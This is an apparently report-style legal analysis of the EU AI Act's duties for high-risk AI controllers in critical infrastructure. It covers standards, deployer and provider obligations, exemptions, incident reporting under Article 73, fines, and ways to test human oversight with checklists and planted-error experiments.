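Article 26(8) forbids public bodies to use a high-risk system that they find missing from the EU database. Read literally, this would stop a city's road department from using any high-risk traffic-light controller. A court would almost certainly reject that reading, because Article 49(3) exempts critical infrastructure from public authorities' duty to register their use of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment added Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines, so the Commission could use them to correct the mistake.

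### What a harmonised standard does

Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but if a provider follows one cited in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The provider then does not have to explain from first principles why its design satisfies a phrase such as "effectively overseen", and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

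The European Parliament's briefing on the timetable reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management. The others were still in development, including the draft on human oversight, whose public enquiry had just closed.

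EN 18286 helps a provider organise its work. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces the contents of the October 2025 draft, which had clauses on staff competence, suppliers, changes to AI systems, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. A provider that follows the standard should know which version of its model each customer runs, but it could still sell a controller whose fallback takes a minute too long.

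The legal effect of EN 18286 is also less certain than that of the standards to come. After the formal vote closed in June 2026, CEN's catalogue listed it as not yet harmonised, and publication by CEN is not the same as citation in the Official Journal. The presumption in Article 40(1) also covers only the requirements in Section 2, whereas quality management, the subject of EN 18286, is in Section 3. The 2026 amendment mentions a presumption for both sections, so the legislators probably expect one, but they left Article 40(1) unchanged.

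About a year passed between the enquiry draft of EN 18286 and its publication. The draft standard on human oversight appeared in August 2026, so at the same pace it would be published in August 2027. That would leave the Commission less than four months to assess and cite it before the duties begin.

The Commission can fill a gap in harmonised standards with its own "common specifications", which create the same presumption of conformity. It may do so only if it does not expect a suitable standard to be cited in the Official Journal within a reasonable period, so a nearly finished draft may prevent it from acting. Common specifications would also put more pressure on providers than standards do, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

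### The deployer's duties

Once the system is running, Article 26 places most of the daily work on the infrastructure company. It must use the system according to the instructions, assign qualified people to oversee it under Article 26(2), and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. For the pump controller, the data duty would mean replacing broken pressure sensors and telling the provider when a new housing estate has changed the district's demand.

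The training duty in Article 26(2) became more important in 2026, when the European Union's legislators softened the general rule on AI literacy in Article 4 but left this duty unchanged. They explained in recital 8 that a strict literacy duty would not suit every company and would burden smaller ones. A utility may therefore give general staff a modest introduction to AI, but the person who oversees a high-risk controller must be competent.

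Besides monitoring the system, the company must act on risks and serious incidents. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor, and the authorities.

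Suspending a controller requires a more robust fallback than an emergency stop does. An operator who halts a controller at night may need the old pump rule for a few hours, but a company that suspends it because the provider has found a fault in the model may need the rule for months, through a summer drought or winter freeze in which nobody has tested it. A company without such a fallback must either break the law or interrupt the supply. Article 26 makes no exception for this case, so a company that buys a controller ought to plan for it.

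The company must also keep the logs, cooperate with the authorities and, as an employer, inform the affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. Informing them could help oversight, because operators know which shifts are understaffed and which alarms they ignore, and their representatives can raise this before the system is in use. However, Article 26(7) only requires the employer to inform them, so any right to be heard has to come from other law.

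### When the utility is also the provider

A grid company that trains its own controller and runs it under its own name must meet all the duties described in the last four subsections. It assesses its own product, writes instructions for its own staff, and monitors the system under both sets of rules. Eurelectric asked the Commission to confirm that internal use has this effect, and the Act's definitions leave little doubt that it does.

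Under Article 25, a company also becomes the provider of a high-risk system already on the market, and takes on the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on the system or makes a substantial modification to it. A water company that retrains a purchased controller on its own data, in a way the vendor had not planned for, may well have made a substantial modification.

The dual role improves the flow of information. The engineers who know the model work for the same company as the operators, so trade secrets are no obstacle, and the utility can test the controller with its own control room staff. But it also removes the check provided by a separate buyer, which has its own reasons to question a vendor's accuracy figures or refuse a poor manual. Inside one company, the department that wants the controller in service may also write the documents that declare it safe, and internal control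 does not require anyone else to review them.

Pisz-Weglarz (2025), in *Evaluation of the impact of the AI act on transmission system operators*, a master's thesis at the Vienna University of Technology, worked out what all this means for companies that run high-voltage grids. She went through the whole Act and drew up three checklists, covering the requirements for high-risk systems, the provider's obligations and the deployer's obligations. She found three points on which the text gave a grid company too little guidance:

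- which of its activities count as the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- what a safety component is
- how to assess its own risk when no guidelines exist.

In her method, the company first rates each activity as high, medium or low risk, drawing on existing practice among grid companies, and then assesses how critical to safety the AI system within that activity is. For compliance, she started from ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and added controls for the legal requirements it does not cover. She divided the tasks between grid specialists and IT staff, and used Austrian Power Grid as a case study of measures already in place.

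The thesis is practical and shows that a company can begin without waiting for European standards. Its findings on unclear terms have also held up, since the Commission's draft guidelines and the 2026 amendment both later tried to define a safety component more precisely. Companies that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse some of that work for EN 18286, because the draft of that standard includes a table matching the two. But the thesis comes from one author and one company's experience. Its checklists help organise duties but cannot show whether the company's operators would catch a wrong command.

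### Two exemptions for infrastructure

Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems from Annex III. Infrastructure systems are exempt. Eurelectric also asked whether a company that uses its own system internally must carry out the assessment, and for a grid or gas controller it need not.

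The right to an explanation in Article 86 does not cover infrastructure either. Both exemptions seem sensible for a pump controller, which does not make decisions about individuals, but less so for software that chooses which districts lose power when the grid is short of electricity. If the same poor neighbourhood is cut off every time, its residents have no right under Article 86 to learn why, and the operator will not have had to assess in advance who would be affected.

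The exemption from Article 27 also removes a check on human oversight. The Article 27 assessment includes a description of how the deployer implements human oversight, and the deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority. No other part of the Act requires deployers to document their oversight arrangements for an authority before using a system. A hospital or welfare office may have to carry out this assessment, but a grid company does not.

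### Reporting a failure

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain kinds of harm. A system's failure to issue a command can count, as can issuing a wrong one. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authority of the member state where it happened.

| Consequence | Latest date for the provider's report |
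|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

These are outer limits, and Article 73 requires the provider to report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one (reproduced in DATUREX, *Reporting of serious incidents*). The two-day limit for infrastructure runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident (Springlex, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*). If a utility waits a day before calling the vendor, the vendor may have only one day left.

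The word "irreversible" makes it unclear when the two-day limit applies. After the Iberian blackout, for instance, the power came back. If a learned controller caused a similar event, its provider could argue that the disruption was serious but reversible, so the two-day limit did not apply. The longer limits would then apply only if somebody had died or suffered serious harm, and otherwise there might be nothing to report. It seems unlikely that legislators wanted reports only of disruptions that are never repaired, but the text supports the argument. Soon after the Parliament's vote, *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) pointed out that the threshold would be difficult to judge uniformly.

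Two days is also a short time for finding a cause. The final report on the Iberian blackout, for comparison, was published in 2026. Article 73 does not require that degree of certainty and lets a provider send an incomplete report first. But if controllers from different vendors act on the same network, each provider can plausibly believe for weeks that another's product was responsible. A provider also must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities, so a vendor that retrains its model remotely would have to hold back the next update.

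### Overlap with resilience and cybersecurity law

Infrastructure companies already report failures under other laws, two of which require a first report sooner than Article 73 of the AI Act does. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law for important services, requires an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive also requires a first notification within 24 hours when an incident significantly disrupts an essential service.

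To avoid duplication, Article 73(9) narrows the duty to report serious incidents for providers that are subject to equivalent reporting rules in other EU laws. These providers need only report breaches of fundamental rights (*Article 73 reporting of serious incidents*). The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that the draft treats NIS2 as such a law for critical infrastructure. Providers would report other failures through the cybersecurity channel.

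Operators should not have to file duplicate reports during an emergency, but it is doubtful that NIS2 reporting is equivalent to reporting under the AI Act. NIS2 concerns events that compromise network and information systems or the data and services they carry. When a learned controller misjudges an unusually cold night, the software is running, the data are intact and nobody has broken in, so a company could reasonably conclude that this is not a cybersecurity incident. If it does report one, the report goes to cybersecurity authorities, who need not ask for the model version or whether an operator tried to intervene. The authority that supervises AI could therefore learn of the failure late.

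The exception in Article 73(9) applies to providers under equivalent reporting rules, so a grid company that built its own controller would benefit, while a small software vendor outside NIS2 would have to report the same kind of failure in full. Article 26(5), which requires deployers to inform the authorities, has no such exception for infrastructure. A grid company that is both provider and deployer would therefore seem to be excused as provider but still obliged to report as deployer, which at least keeps the AI authority informed.

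The resilience directive could help more with oversight than with reporting. It requires critical entities to assess the risks to their services and take measures against them. A company could include the failure of its learned controller in that assessment, along with the results of fallback tests. The 2026 amendment removed one smaller overlap. A high-risk system that meets certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of digital products, now counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15, but not the accuracy or robustness requirements.

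### Authorities and fines

National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules for critical infrastructure. The amendment gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive power over some systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them, but it excluded the critical infrastructure systems in Annex III, point 2. If a large AI company sold a control-room assistant built on its own model, and the assistant was a safety component, national authorities would supervise it. These authorities are closer to the networks and to the regulators who know them. However, delays in setting them up helped to delay the duties, and a vendor with customers in several countries may face different views of what effective oversight means.

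EduVerse's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the maximum fines. Breaching most provider and deployer duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and giving misleading information up to 7.5 million euros or 1%. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. The 2026 amendment extended the lower limit to companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category.

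The maximum fines therefore differ widely. A grid company with a turnover of 4 billion euros could be fined up to 120 million euros for failing to assign competent overseers. A vendor with a turnover of 10 million euros, which designed the controller and its stop function, could be fined at most 300,000 euros. Small companies need some protection, since a fine of 15 million euros would put this vendor out of business. But a fine that small will have little effect on whether a small vendor spends half a million euros on testing, and losing its customers is probably the greater threat.

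Each member state decides to what extent its public authorities, which may include the owners of traffic lights, can be fined. The €15 million ceiling does not cover breaches of the provider's reporting duty in Article 73, so penalties for a late report depend mainly on national rules. Member states may use warnings and other measures as well as fines.

### Whether any step tests the oversight

None of these steps expressly requires anyone to test how an operator responds to a failing controller. Internal control is largely an examination of documents. Registration identifies the provider to the authority, and incident reports arrive when oversight may already have failed.

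The strongest legal basis for testing oversight is Article 9, on risk management. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes oversight as a risk control that the provider must implement and verify, and notes that the technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures. Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before sale, against metrics and thresholds it has defined in advance, to ensure that the system complies with Section 2. That section includes Article 14, so an authority could argue that the provider has to test oversight with people. However, the provider chooses the metric, and could measure only whether the stop button halts the software within one second, which would not test the operator.

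*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), a position paper from psychology and computer science, describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor can use a checklist, or researchers can run experiments on the people who oversee the system. The table applies both to the pump controller. Some of the checklist items come from the paper, and the experiments are illustrations.

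| Article 14(4) | Checklist item | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | Operators have had adequate training on the controller's limits | Replay a cold night in which the controller slows the wrong pump; count who notices, and when |
| (b) Automation bias | Someone has made operators aware of it | Mix wrong recommendations with correct ones; count approvals |
| (c) Interpret the output | The manual explains each status light | Pause the simulation and ask what the controller will do next |
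| (d) Override | The screen has an override function | Send a wrong command; check whether the operator's correction lasts |
| (e) Stop | There is a stop button | Have operators press it during the morning peak; record the lowest pressure |

The main weakness of checklists is that a company could satisfy every item in the middle column and still do badly in the right-hand one. Langer and colleagues warn that checklists may miss the Act's aim of reducing risk. A good checklist is also hard to write, because auditors could keep adding items, such as operators' skills or the longest permissible shift. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the audit. However, checklists are quick and cheap, and they can find some real faults without an experiment, such as a controller with no stop button.

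Experiments measure what Article 14 is supposed to achieve, but they need people who can design and interpret them. Langer and colleagues point out that results from one setting may not carry over to another. A test may also go out of date when the provider updates the system or the staff change. Firm conclusions, such as which explanation helps operators most, usually require several studies.

The number of trials is a large part of the cost. Suppose a grid company wants to know whether a new display helps operators to catch more wrong commands. With a 5% risk of seeing a difference that does not exist and an 80% chance of finding a real one, a standard approximation gives the number of planted errors needed for each display:

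errors = 7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that operators catch with the old and new displays. If the new display raises the share from 60% to 80%, the company needs about 79 errors per display. At five errors per simulator session, that takes 16 sessions per display, or 32 in total, which a large control room could manage in a few months. If the share rises only from 70% to 80%, the company needs about 290 errors per display, or 116 sessions in total. The real numbers would be higher, because errors that the same person sees are not independent. A small water company with six operators could not run either study on its own.

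Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. This seems the wrong trigger for control rooms. Checklist answers about oversight are usually clear, such as whether there is a stop button, but a "yes" may be weak evidence that the oversight works. It would be better to choose the method based on the possible harm and how long people have to respond. A controller for a region's voltage or a city's water pressure would need an experiment before it goes into service and a smaller one after each major change. For a leak detector on a rural main, a checklist and occasional drills are probably enough.

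Langer and colleagues also mention disputes about what counts as fair, but these matter little in a control room, as was the case with Laux and Ruschemeier's objections. Cost is still a problem for companies without a simulator, and a national regulatory sandbox could help them. The amended Article 57 requires every member state to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, four months before the duties begin. A small vendor could agree a plan there that includes planted errors.

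The Commission could also make such tests more common without a new law. It must issue guidance on monitoring after sale, with a template, by 2 September 2027. If the template had a field for the share of wrong outputs that operators caught in exercises, providers would have to report that figure or explain why they had none.

Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass an after-the-fact audit, because a company can always justify in hindsight what it did. An infrastructure company can avoid this if, before the first exercise, it writes down the detection rate and response time it will accept and decides what it will change if its operators fall short.
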